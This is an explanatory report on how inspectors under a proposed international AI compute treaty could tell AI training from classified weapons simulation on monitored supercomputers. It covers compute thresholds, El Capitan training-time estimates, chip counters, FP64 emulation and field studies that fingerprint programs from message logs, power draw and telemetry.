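# Telling classified supercomputing apart from AI training on monitored chips

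## What a monitor of secret computers must establish

An international agreement on artificial intelligence could cap the computing used to train any single AI model. Training at the largest scale takes thousands of accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that do many calculations in parallel. Physicists, defence ministries and weapons laboratories use the same chips, and the defence and weapons work is often secret. Exempting the computers used for secret work would let a state hide a forbidden training run among them, but covering them would require an outside monitor to check computers whose programs the owner refuses to show.

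Suppose a weapons laboratory declares 10,000 accelerators and states that they run nuclear simulations. Without seeing any code, an inspector from outside the programme can count the chips, record their serial numbers, point cameras at the racks and read the electricity meter. If the chips are Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre accelerator, the meter should show 10 megawatts or somewhat more. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s and judge that satellites reliably find facilities above that size. The machine's existence and capacity are therefore not much in doubt. But a simulation and a training run can use the same racks and network, so an inspector who has counted every chip still cannot tell which is running.

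### How long a forbidden run would take

The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each one an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is the size above which an agreement bans a run or puts it under supervision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats size as an imperfect stand-in for danger, because nobody can yet reliably tell dangerous AI development from safe AI development.

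The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt work on AI far beyond human ability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. They calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Scaling that up to the laboratory's 10,000 chips, and adding a looser limit of 10^26, gives these times:

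| Size of run | On 16 H100s | On 10,000 H100s | Share of the larger machine's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | 7.3 days | 17 minutes | 0.003% |
| 10^24 operations | 2 years | 28 hours | 0.3% |
| 10^26 operations | 200 years | 117 days | 32% |

A cheat would need longer than the table shows, because large machines lose some efficiency as they grow, but the differences between the rows matter more than the exact figures. A violation of the 10^26 limit would take a third of a year, while a violation of a 10^24 limit could be finished within a long weekend.

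Thresholds would probably also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the operations needed for a given level of AI ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and the same laboratory could train it in about a day.

### Training, simulation and signal processing

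A neural network is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them a little at a time over a long series of nearly identical steps. Each step has four parts:

1. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the network and measure how far its output is from the right answer.
2. In the backward pass, they work back through the network's layers and calculate a gradient for every parameter: the direction and strength of the change that would shrink the error. This takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass.
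3. Many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different examples, so they exchange their gradients and average them. The traffic runs over the interconnect, the fast network that lets many accelerators work on one job.
4. In the optimiser update, the chips use the averaged gradients to change the parameters, and the next step begins.

Scher and Thiergart estimate the size of the gradient exchange for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. For much of its training, each copy of the model ran on a group of 128 H100s, and a step took about 6.2 seconds. With 16 bits for each gradient, every group had to send about 810 gigabytes per step and receive as much back, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. A monitor might hope to recognise training from outside by this pattern of heavy computation and traffic, repeated every few seconds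 for weeks.

Training usually follows this pattern because it is efficient, but developers could depart from it. Scher and Thiergart review experiments in which separate groups of chips trained alone for 100 steps or more before comparing results, and others that compressed the gradients about a hundredfold. Although most of this work used small models, Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined developer could cut the traffic by a factor of 10,000.

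Simulation here means non-AI scientific computing that solves physical equations step by step. The program divides an object or a volume of gas into cells, calculates how pressure, temperature and motion change in each cell over a tiny time interval, then repeats this for the next interval. Each chip handles one region and exchanges values with the chips handling neighbouring regions. Rounding errors can build up over many intervals, so most physical simulation has relied on 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), whereas AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer.

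Signal processing turns raw recordings from a radar, a sonar or a radio receiver into something an analyst can use. The program filters out noise, splits the signal into its frequencies and looks for known shapes, applying the same short calculation to each new stretch of data. When it runs live, it processes data at the rate the sensor delivers it.

Simulation therefore alternates between bursts of arithmetic and bursts of traffic, so a regular pattern in power draw does not by itself indicate AI training. Numerical precision seems to distinguish the two more clearly, at least as long as the classified simulation codes do need FP64.

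### Three questions with different answers

To tell whether a chip is being used for training, a monitor needs to know what training generally looks like, but nothing about the secret program. The evidence can come from telemetry, which is what a chip reports about itself, or from off-chip sensors that the monitor owns, such as power meters. Telemetry passes through equipment that the operator controls, so the operator may be able to falsify it. Even accurate readings could mislead the monitor. Scher and Thiergart think many of these tests would be easy to fool, for instance by running the training 20% slower so that it resembles something else, and a state could accept that slowdown. If an agreement permits training runs below a threshold, the monitor would also have to establish how large the run is.

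A monitor may also need to check whether a machine is running the work that was declared. One method is to measure the declared work once, keep that as a reference recording, and compare later measurements with it. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code during the recording, so that they know what they are measuring. After that, inspectors would need only the sensors, unless the readings drifted and they had to ask to see code again. For AI services, inspectors could watch a model handle harmless data and never see the sensitive data. That helps much less with a nuclear weapons code, because the program itself is secret. It is also not known how much the readings of one program vary from day to day, which Scher and Thiergart list as a main uncertainty even for AI.

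The other method is for the monitor to re-run a sample of the declared work on trusted hardware and check that it gives the recorded result. This provides much stronger evidence, but the code and data have to enter a computer that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart warn that building one might take years of collaboration, since each side would worry about hidden weaknesses in the other's chips.

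*How much computing ran?* In *compute accounting*, the operator shows that permitted work used up so much of the machine that too little remained for a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe how to estimate the total from electricity. With P(t) as the power draw at time t and e(t) as the operations that the chip gets from each joule of energy, the number of operations N over a period is

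N = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

The power is easy to measure, but the efficiency e(t) is harder because it depends on the kind of work, the clock speed, the cooling and even the wear on the chip. A power reading may therefore fit several possible workloads. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have done 100 operations of work A or 200 of work B, and a second could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator who did 200 operations on each server can claim to have done 100 on each, which hides as much computing as it declares. Baker and colleagues propose rejecting combinations of claims that are this inefficient.

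As the table above shows, the laboratory must account for a little over two thirds of its machine's time to rule out a 10^26 run within one year, and for more than 99.7% to rule out a 10^24 run. A method with a 5% margin of error would be precise enough for the first limit, unless the operator spread the run over six years or pooled several machines, but not for the second. Baker and colleagues consider only violations that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from noise.

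Evidence on one of these questions does not answer the others. A sensor that separates training from simulation in a laboratory does not measure how many operations ran, and even a perfect count of operations would not identify the kind of work. A monitor does not always need to answer every question, because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, an operator need not explain what its chips are doing if the chips physically cannot exchange data fast enough to join a large run.

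### Two errors and a secret

A monitor can make two kinds of error. *Missed training* means that it accepts a forbidden run as permitted work. A *false alarm* means that it flags permitted work as a possible violation.

The monitor exists to prevent missed training, and it faces a capable adversary. Scher and Thiergart assume states that would spend billions of dollars on evasion. They think verification should aim to make violations many times more expensive, for example by stretching the time needed for a forbidden run more than a hundredfold. At a hundredfold, the 117 days in the table would become 32 years. A disguise that works in the first hour of a run will probably work in the last, so the monitor's thousands of hourly chances to notice a large run are not independent.

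False alarms might be the milder kind of error at an ordinary data centre, but at a weapons laboratory each one leads to an awkward request. A test that wrongly flags one in every hundred hours of honest work would raise about 88 false alarms on a machine that runs all year. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors may need to see more sensitive material when a reading looks wrong. The operator must then either reveal secrets to show it did nothing wrong or refuse and look guilty.

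Compute accounting can cause the same problem. Baker and colleagues would have the monitor assume that the operator's programs are very efficient, so that nobody can hide work by claiming their code is inefficient. They note that honest operators may then fail to account for all their computing. This seems especially likely for simulations, because many physics codes leave the arithmetic units idle while they wait for data from memory.

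The remaining constraint is that the monitor must not learn what the hidden computation is. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which the openness that proves compliance is thought to make a state less safe. More access would reduce both kinds of error, but the operator has good reason to refuse it. Some proposals for AI companies ease the problem by waiting for secrets to go out of date. Scher and Thiergart imagine inspectors who live on site, with little contact with home, until that happens, which in AI might take months or a couple of years. Nuclear weapon designs stay sensitive for longer, and American law has treated information about them as secret by default since 1946.

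### What the proposals say about military machines

No agreement of this kind is in force as of December 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight schemes, all of them proposals. None of the measures in their comparison is specific to classified or non-AI work.

Several authors suggest avoiding the problem. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, and prefer tracking AI chips to inspecting every data centre, partly because some data centres run classified government networks. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. This advice is sensible for new buildings, but it doesn't help with a laboratory that already has 10,000 accelerators and uses them for physics.

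Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that future treaties may have to govern even those uses. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort, with special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate facility that both sides have checked. Their assumption concerns secret AI, whereas a monitor dealing with secret simulations would have to recognise a program that is not AI.

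The proposals deal only briefly with telling AI from other kinds of computing. Scher and Thiergart give it one paragraph. They expect that the methods they discuss for telling one kind of AI work from another (re-running, code review and chip readings) can also tell AI from everything else. Their only worked example is cryptocurrency mining, where the result itself proves that the work took place. Baker and colleagues briefly list several options. The operator could move the work to chips that are not specialised for AI, or do the same task with neural networks so that checks designed for AI apply. Otherwise the two sides could develop a re-running protocol for the particular program, or classify the work as non-AI from its code, its data traffic or the layout of the machine. If the work is not sensitive, they could open it to inspection.

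Few of these options are practical for a weapons laboratory. Moving to other chips would mean giving up the machine it has bought, and replacing trusted physics codes with neural networks would be scientifically risky. The remaining options are a protocol, which nobody has written for classified codes, and workload classification, which would have to work without exposing those codes. Baker and colleagues also rely on whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, but they concede that strict compartmentalisation and employee loyalty might defeat both, and weapons laboratories are organised around compartmentalisation and loyalty.

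Scher and colleagues address military computers most directly. Their draft treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and lists "every supercomputer" among its examples. Article VII lets the treaty's technical body restrict the numerical precision at which chips operate, to separate AI from other work. A chip confined to FP64 could still run traditional simulations but would train a model slowly. The same article allows lighter treatment of sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. In their notes, they acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of data centres whose work has "nothing to do with AI", but they insist that verification would still be necessary. They leave the method to negotiation between the technical body and the owners, and they worry that other states would see the special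 treatment as unfair.

One proposal is to switch the chips off if verification fails and keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on this last resort, but they set aside questions of sovereignty. A company could survive a shutdown, but a nuclear-armed state would be agreeing in advance to stop its weapons simulations whenever a foreign inspector remained unconvinced. A state seems unlikely to sign unless the checks were good enough to make shutdowns rare.

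## What defence supercomputers run and how it overlaps with AI training

The difficulty of the checks would depend on what defence machines run, and the United States publishes more about this than other nuclear states do. The largest machine known to run classified work is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), one of three American nuclear weapons laboratories. According to LLNL's *El Capitan* page, it has 46,080 AMD MI300A accelerators, and LLNL puts its peak power at 36 megawatts. Each MI300A combines a GPU with ordinary processor cores that share its memory. LLNL (2026) says the machine is used for weapon certification, fusion research, studying how materials behave under extreme conditions, nonproliferation and counterterrorism.

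Livermore planned AI work for El Capitan from the start. Livermore Chamber's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's El Capitan verified as the world's fastest supercomputer*, a repost of the laboratory's announcement, lists "intelligent AI assistants trained on classified data" among the intended uses. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the computing centre was offering language models to users in its classified zone. The centre also had clusters on which users could train models on laboratory data or fine-tune finished models by training them further. Westlund gives no sizes for these jobs. Some of the AI work may not run on El Capitan, since LLNL's *Lab at a Glance* (2025) also mentions three SambaNova systems and a Cerebras engine, which are specialised AI machines.

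Los Alamos, another of the weapons laboratories, has a supercomputer called Venado with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. NNSA (2025), the agency in charge of the laboratories, announced that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's reasoning models. Running a finished model is called *inference* and involves no training. Venado could also train models, but a large run would take far longer than on El Capitan, which has about 18 times as many accelerators.

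The laboratory's next classified machine, Mission, will replace Crossroads. LANL's *Los Alamos National Laboratory announces 2 new supercomputers* (2025) describes Mission as exclusively classified, operational in 2027 and able to serve several groups of users at once. Mission uses Nvidia's Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs. In LANL's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), the chief architect, Galen Shipman, stresses memory bandwidth per CPU core and support for irregular applications, while the programme director, Ben Santos, presents the GPUs mainly as AI hardware. Their comments suggest that much of the weapons simulation will run on the CPUs, although neither man says so.

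The US military's own research computing looks much smaller. Its High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP) has five centres and mentions work up to top-secret and special-access levels. A purchase in fiscal year 2022 added ten petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second), raising the total to 118, about 4% of El Capitan's peak. According to HPCMP's *New HPC Systems at the Army Research Laboratory DoD Supercomputing Research Center*, over three of the ten were for AI. A Navy machine added 17 more in 2023, for both physics and AI (Cuicchi, 2023, *New Supercomputer at Navy DoD Supercomputing Resource Center Adds Over 17 petaFLOPS*). The Pentagon also buys computing outside this programme. DIGITIMES reports a contract for a private cloud whose highly classified workloads include AI model training.

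Much less information is available on China, Russia, France and the UK. China's LineShine displaced El Capitan at the top of the TOP500 ranking in June 2026, but TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) places it at a national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen and does not call it a defence machine. A monitor could not use the ranking as an inventory, because owners choose whether to enter it. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* points out that LineShine's debut ended years of Chinese absence.

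### How fast El Capitan could train a large model

Once an operator has declared its chips, a monitor can estimate how long a large training run would take if the whole machine worked on it:

days to 10^26 = 10^26 / (chips × peak 16-bit rate × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the run achieves, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. AMD (2025) gives the MI300A a 16-bit peak of 980.6 teraFLOPS, or 980.6 × 10^12 operations per second. At 35% utilisation, El Capitan would perform

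46,080 × 980.6 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 86,400 ≈ 1.37 × 10^24 operations a day

and would reach 10^26 in 73 days. It would pass 10^24, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in under 18 hours.

Livermore gives the machine's half-precision (16-bit) peak as 18,248 petaFLOPS, much lower than the 45,186 petaFLOPS you get by multiplying AMD's per-chip rate by the number of chips. The table shows both.

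| Utilisation | Days to 10^26, AMD's rate | Days to 10^26, Livermore's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 128 | 317 |
| 35% | 73 | 181 |
| 50% | 51 | 127 |

A cautious monitor would use AMD's rate, because underestimating the machine's capacity could cause it to miss a run. It might double that rate, because the chip's 8-bit peak is twice as high. A run that used 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation would take only 37 days.

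The 35% is an assumption, but measurements on other supercomputers make it reasonable. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports training at about 40% of the advertised peak on Frontier, an American supercomputer with an earlier AMD chip, and at 23% in a run on 6,144 GPUs. Part of the shortfall on Frontier came from the advertised figure itself, since even a simple hardware test reached only 125 of the advertised 192 teraFLOPS. The evidence for El Capitan's own type of chip comes from a smaller machine in Stuttgart, where *Evaluating AMD Instinct™ MI300A APU* (Dickmann, Offenhäuser and colleagues, 2025) found that the speed of language-model training rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to 256. El Capitan has 180 times as many, so its utilisation in a very large run could be well below 35%. Even at 20%, the run would take well under a year.

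### What chip counters can show

Accelerators use different circuits for different kinds of arithmetic. Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time and are fastest at low precision. Training consists largely of matrix multiplication. On the MI300A, AMD's peak for 16-bit matrix multiplication is eight times its peak for the same operation in FP64. Someone who trained in FP64 to disguise the run as a physics simulation would therefore need about 19 months instead of 73 days.

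Chips also have counters that show which circuits are busy. KempnerPulse, a program from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reads these counters on Nvidia GPUs and sorts each chip's activity into one of twelve categories. According to the institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, the program tries its rules in order and stops at the first match. If the matrix units are active at least 50% of the time and the chip's processors as a whole at least 60%, the label is "tensor-heavy compute", which covers both training and large-scale inference. Lower activity, down to 15% for the matrix units, is labelled "tensor compute". The program checks for scientific work, which it recognises by FP64 activity of at least 20%, only if neither of these labels applies.

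The program helps people tune their own jobs, and its thresholds would not stop someone from cheating. An operator could avoid both tensor labels by holding matrix activity just below 15%. If matrix activity roughly equals the share of peak speed achieved, a machine the size of El Capitan could still perform 10^26 operations in about six months. The operator might also falsify the counter telemetry. AMD's chips would need their own thresholds.

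Genuine simulations may also fail the test, because many of them barely use the FP64 units. TOP500 ranks machines by Linpack, a benchmark that keeps those units busy by solving a dense system of equations. Another benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), is closer to many physics codes. Each of its equations links only a few neighbouring cells, so the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. El Capitan reaches 1,809 petaFLOPS on Linpack but only 17.41 on HPCG, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). A program like HPCG would probably never approach 20% FP64 activity. KempnerPulse would be more likely to classify it as memory-bound, as it would much language-model inference.

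Los Alamos's emphasis on memory bandwidth and irregular applications suggests that its classified codes resemble HPCG more than Linpack. Unclassified applications from the weapons-simulation programme may be better stand-ins than either benchmark. LLNL required a demonstration of at least three of these applications before El Capitan entered the classified environment, and a monitor could ask to test its methods on them.

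### Simulations that look like AI

Precision distinguishes defence simulations from AI training only while the simulations use FP64 circuits, and some new chips have very few of them. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured Nvidia's B200 at 36.3 teraFLOPS in FP64 matrix multiplication, up from 18.9 for the older H200. Nvidia then cut FP64 performance sharply in the B300. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) gives Nvidia's FP64 figures as 296 teraFLOPS for a board of eight B200s and 10 for a board of eight B300s. The US military is already buying this newer type of chip, and the Naval Postgraduate School commissioned a GB300 system in July 2026, according to its announcement, *NPS Launches First NVIDIA DGX GB300 AI Supercomputer in U.S. Military* (2026).

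Scientists can recover the lost precision through *emulation*, which assembles one FP64 result from many low-precision ones. A method called the Ozaki-II scheme does this with remainders. Suppose a chip can multiply only single-digit numbers and has to find 17 × 23:

1. Divide both numbers by 7, 8 and 9 and keep the remainders, which are 3, 1 and 8 for 17, and 2, 7 and 5 for 23.
2. Multiply the matching remainders to get 6, 7 and 40, then reduce these by the same divisors to 6, 7 and 4.
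3. Find the number below 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 that leaves those remainders. Only 391 does, and it is the right answer.

For a real calculation, the program scales the entries of two matrices to large whole numbers and multiplies the matrices of remainders on the low-precision units. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) adapts the scheme to FP8, an 8-bit format common in AI, because recent Nvidia chips have become slower at 8-bit whole numbers. With 12 divisors, each FP64 matrix multiplication takes 37 FP8 ones. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) divides the B300's FP8 peak of 5,000 teraFLOPS by 37 and gets an upper bound of about 135 teraFLOPS of emulated FP64. The chip's native FP64 rate is about 1.4 teraFLOPS, according to *Ozaki 2.5* (2026). The 135 figure is a projection, but *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*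 (2025) showed that emulation works in a test on a consumer graphics card.

A simulation that relied on emulation would keep the low-precision matrix units busy and leave the FP64 units nearly idle, much as training does. KempnerPulse would probably label it tensor-heavy. A monitor would then need other evidence, such as the pattern of messages between chips.

Researchers disagree about how much simulation will move to emulation. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* treats it as the normal way to multiply FP64 matrices on the new chips. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) examines 47 configurations of eleven scientific applications and benchmarks and concludes that substantial native FP64 remains necessary, since real applications do much besides multiplying dense matrices. If the weapons codes resemble HPCG, the second view fits them better, because emulation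 would do little for them and the B300's native FP64 rate is so low that arithmetic limits even calculations normally limited by memory. Weapons laboratories therefore have good reason to keep buying chips with substantial native FP64, and the counters remain somewhat useful on those chips.

Simulations that contain neural networks are harder to tell apart from AI training, because the network calculates part of the physics. One of the test programs in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* combines LAMMPS, which simulates the motion of atoms, with MACE, a neural network that estimates the forces between them. At each time step, the network predicts the energy of the atoms in a forward pass. A backward pass then calculates how that energy would change if each atom moved, which gives the forces. The chips therefore alternate between forward and backward passes, as they do in training, but no optimiser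 update changes the parameters. Livermore's classified work may include something similar, since LLNL (2025) expected El Capitan to run simulations "in concert with" large machine-learning tools for the nuclear stockpile.

### Separate chips for simulation

Some of these difficulties would disappear if defence users had machines that were good at simulation and poor at training. Baker and colleagues list a move to less AI-specialised chips as one option. Such a machine can be fast: LineShine has no GPUs and still beats El Capitan on both Linpack and HPCG. Los Alamos has also put much of its design effort for Mission into ordinary processors.

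Any machine with fast FP64 arithmetic can use it for training. At its Linpack speed of 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second, LineShine would need 527 days to reach 10^26 operations but just over five days to reach 10^24. Training would probably run less efficiently than Linpack, though the processors may also be faster at lower precision. The ability to train in FP64 also weakens the precision limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If El Capitan could use only FP64 and still achieved 35% utilisation, a 10^26 run would take 585 days instead of 73, and a 10^24 run would take six. This eightfold slowdown is far short of the hundredfold one that Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming for. Separate hardware could therefore support a high compute threshold, especially with an annual inspection, but not a low one.

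The laboratories also don't much want to separate the two kinds of work. Livermore and Los Alamos want simulation and AI on the same machine so that each can use the other's output, and a state that gave this up would expect its rivals to do the same. Separating the work within one machine seems more realistic. If Mission's simulations run mostly on its ordinary processors, a monitor could concentrate on the GPUs, but would then be watching secret AI work, much of which an agreement would allow.

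### Permitted AI work on the same machines

Much defence AI may fall below 10^22 operations, where the draft treaty's monitoring begins. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes training a model of 350 million parameters on 256 GPUs at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre whose computers serve users at several security levels. By a common estimate of six training operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, the model would have needed nearly 5 trillion tokens to reach 10^22 operations.

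Adapting a much larger model can also stay below the limit. Dickmann and colleagues assembled 20 billion tokens of text and worked with a 24-billion-parameter model. Training that model on all the text once would take about 2.9 × 10^21 operations, or three minutes on El Capitan at 35% utilisation. A laboratory that wanted an assistant familiar with its classified reports might run many jobs of this size.

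A detector that checked only for the presence of AI would flag all of these jobs, as well as the language models on Venado and any simulation that contains a neural network. On a mixed machine, the monitor has to measure how much training takes place, and the size of a single job does not reliably show the total. El Capitan's ordinary queues limit jobs to 24 hours and, without special permission, to 4,150 of its 11,520 nodes, each with four chips. One such job could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, half of a 10^24 limit. About 200 of them in succession would reach 10^26 if each loaded the parameters the previous one saved, so the monitor would also need to identify which jobs continue training the same model.

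## Field studies: identifying programs on working supercomputers

Supercomputing centres have long faced a milder version of the monitor's problem. Users can give a program any file name, and many keep the default "a.out", so staff often don't know what their machine is running. Some users have exploited this, and in 2018 Russian officers arrested scientists at a nuclear weapons facility for mining cryptocurrency on its supercomputer. *Taxonomist* (Ates, Tuncer and colleagues, 2019) and *SIREN* (2025), a paper on recognising software on such machines, both cite the case.

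Researchers, many of them at US national laboratories, have tried to recognise programs by their behaviour. Most had the supercomputer owner's permission and could collect data from inside the machine, which a treaty monitor might not be able to do.

### Fingerprints from messages

A program that runs on many processors must send data between them, usually through a standard called the Message Passing Interface (MPI). Logging software can record which kinds of MPI call each processor makes, where it sends data, how many bytes it sends and how often. In *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, Peisert (2010) used such logs from NERSC, an unclassified computing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The programs included models of the atmosphere and fusion plasmas. He trained several classifiers, mostly on runs with 64 processors, and tested them on runs with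 256.

The classifiers mostly failed when given one line of data for each processor. They did much better with averages for the whole run plus a few figures for the first two processors. Two of the four methods then identified eight of nine test runs, not counting a program that was missing from the training data. Three of the nine were runs of the same fusion code with different settings, which makes the result less impressive. Peisert suspects that two processors were enough because the first usually coordinates the others and the second behaves like the rest.

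In *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns* (2012), Whalen, Engle and colleagues studied 328 logs from 19 programs. They first drew each run as a graph of which processors send to which others and looked for exact matches. This recognised only 27% of pairs that came from the same program, because a program's traffic can change with its input and the number of processors. Comparing small recurring patterns among four processors raised the figure to 79% but took days of computing.

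Their best method counted each kind of call and ignored the map. Suppose a processor makes 15 sends, 20 receives and 5 barriers (calls at which processors wait for each other) in one run, and 18, 19 and 4 in another. The proportions are 38%, 50% and 13% in the first run and 44%, 46% and 10% in the second, which are close enough that the difference could be due to chance under a statistical test. If about half the processors or more match, the method treats the two runs as the same program. It correctly matched 92.3% of pairs of runs from the same program, wrongly matched 0.5% of pairs from different programs, and took under two minutes.

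A monitor could use the same method to compare declared work with a single reference recording. At these rates, about eight in 100 honest runs would fail to match it and raise a false alarm. Only one in 200 undeclared programs would pass, provided nobody had designed them to pass.

*Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations* (Whalen, Peisert and Bishop, 2012) applied machine learning to 1,681 logs from 29 programs. The best classifiers had an F-score of 88%, a measure that combines *precision* (the share of identifications that are right) with *recall* (the share of a program's examples that the classifier finds). The test may have been too easy, because the classifiers labeled individual log entries, and entries from the same run could appear in both the training and the test data.

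Most of the errors confused programs that use similar algorithms. PARATEC, a materials-science code, was the hardest program to recognise, and the classifier often mistook it for VASP, another materials-science code. Computer scientists group parallel programs by algorithm into 13 broad classes called "dwarfs". Whalen, Peisert and Bishop expect that recognising a program's class would be considerably easier than recognising the program itself, but they did not measure this.

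Message logging was not widely adopted for policing supercomputers. Berkeley Lab says it slowed programs too much for practical use, and Ates and colleagues put the overhead at 5%. At a weapons laboratory, the logger would also have to run alongside the secret code, on equipment the operator controls.

### How the traffic of simulation and training differs

None of the programs in these message studies trained a large neural network, but the basic difference in traffic is easy to sketch. Suppose six chips share a job:

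| Job | Route of the data | What the messages contain |
|---|---|---|
| Grid simulation | 1 ↔ 2 ↔ 3 ↔ 4 ↔ 5 ↔ 6 | Values at the borders between regions |
| Training | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 → average → 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Gradients for every parameter |

In the simulation, chip 3 exchanges data only with chips 2 and 4, whereas in training every chip contributes to the average and receives it.

Traffic volume may not distinguish a simulation from a training run. A chip that simulates a cube of 500 × 500 × 500 cells and exchanges only the cells on its six faces, about 1.2% of the total, sends 120 megabytes per time interval if each cell holds ten 8-byte values. In the Llama 3.1 run, each chip's share of the gradients was about 6.3 gigabytes per step, but each step took 6.2 seconds. If the simulation completes eight or nine intervals per second, both average about a gigabyte per second per chip. A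 monitor would have to measure the timing to tell them apart, because the simulation sends many small bursts and the training run sends a few large ones.

A map of the traffic can also make training look like a grid simulation. Training software often averages gradients in a ring, with chip 1 passing partial sums to chip 2, which adds its own and passes them on until every chip has the full result. A sensor on the network cables would then detect traffic between neighbours, as it would in a simulation. Software logs might not record the exchange at all, since training on Nvidia chips usually relies on Nvidia's own communication library instead of MPI.

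Some simulations communicate globally. *Spectral methods*, which PARATEC and VASP use, describe a whole volume as a sum of waves, and converting between waves and points in space requires every chip to send a different piece of data to every other chip. Many particle simulations do the same to calculate long-range forces. Solvers like the one in the HPCG benchmark add up a number from every chip at each iteration. This is the same operation as averaging gradients, but with a few bytes instead of gigabytes. In the 19-program study, Whalen and colleagues found that many programs had a phase when every processor communicated with every other, which ruled out simple methods based only on the map.

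*Monte Carlo* simulations are hard to identify for a different reason. Each chip follows the random paths of its own particles, such as neutrons, and may share nothing until the chips add up their counts at the end. Whalen and colleagues left these programs out because they communicate so little. A long period without communication followed by a global sum also resembles AI training in which groups of chips seldom compare results.

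The most distinctive sign of ordinary training is probably a very large global average that recurs at regular intervals and is always the same size. A monitor could look for this sign without identifying any simulation. The field studies did not test this approach, and a developer could weaken the sign by compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often.

### The power draw of a rack

A power meter needs no software on the machine. For *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Copos and Peisert put a sensor on the electricity supply of a 36-node rack at Berkeley Lab and took 120 readings a second. They did the work between 2015 and 2017, on ordinary processors without GPUs. They ran twelve benchmark programs 50 times each, cut the recordings into two-second windows, and trained a classifier on groups of four windows.

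Reported precision reached 97% and recall 95% for particular programs, but results varied widely. The classifier made no errors on three demanding programs, yet it found only 3% of the samples of a program that solves sparse equations. Only 17% of the samples it labelled as a sorting program were labelled correctly. Programs that used a lot of power in a distinctive rhythm were easy to recognise, while those with a flat power curve were hard.

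On a busy rack, the meter measures the total of several jobs. Copos and Peisert imitated this by adding recordings together, and their classifier could still recognise one of the demanding programs among ten others, with precision and recall of about 93%. Large training runs are also demanding and rhythmic, so they might be among the easier programs to spot. However, this classifier could not have labelled one correctly, because it could choose only among the programs in its training data.

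A 2021 replication, *Recognizing HPC Workloads*, also used external power measurements and a fixed set of known benchmarks. It reports an F-score of 98% for shared-memory versions of the benchmarks but 85% for message-passing versions, the kind that large machines run.

### Readings from inside the machine

*Taxonomist* comes closer to what a monitor needs, because it can flag programs it does not recognise. Ates and colleagues developed it at Boston University and Sandia, the third American nuclear weapons laboratory. They collected 721 readings per second from each node of a 52-node Cray computer, including processor use, memory and network traffic. A separate classifier for each of eleven known programs then checked whether the readings matched that program. If no classifier was confident enough, the system labelled the program "unknown".

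The F-score was over 95%, and the system also worked when the researchers left one of the eleven programs out of its training. In another test, it identified five cryptocurrency miners and a password cracker without error. A monitor could use the same approach to detect unfamiliar kinds of undeclared work. But a new simulation from an honest laboratory would also trigger the "unknown" label. All 721 readings are also telemetry, which a dishonest operator could alter.

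Zou, Li and colleagues (2019) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory studied GPUs, the kind of chip that matters most for AI, in *Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines*. They profiled authorised and illicit programs on four generations of GPU machines and trained several classifiers to tell them apart. One of these, a neural network that processes measurements in sequence, was over 95% accurate. They counted malicious or profit-making programs as illicit, so the result does not carry over directly to AI training, which is an authorised use of many machines.

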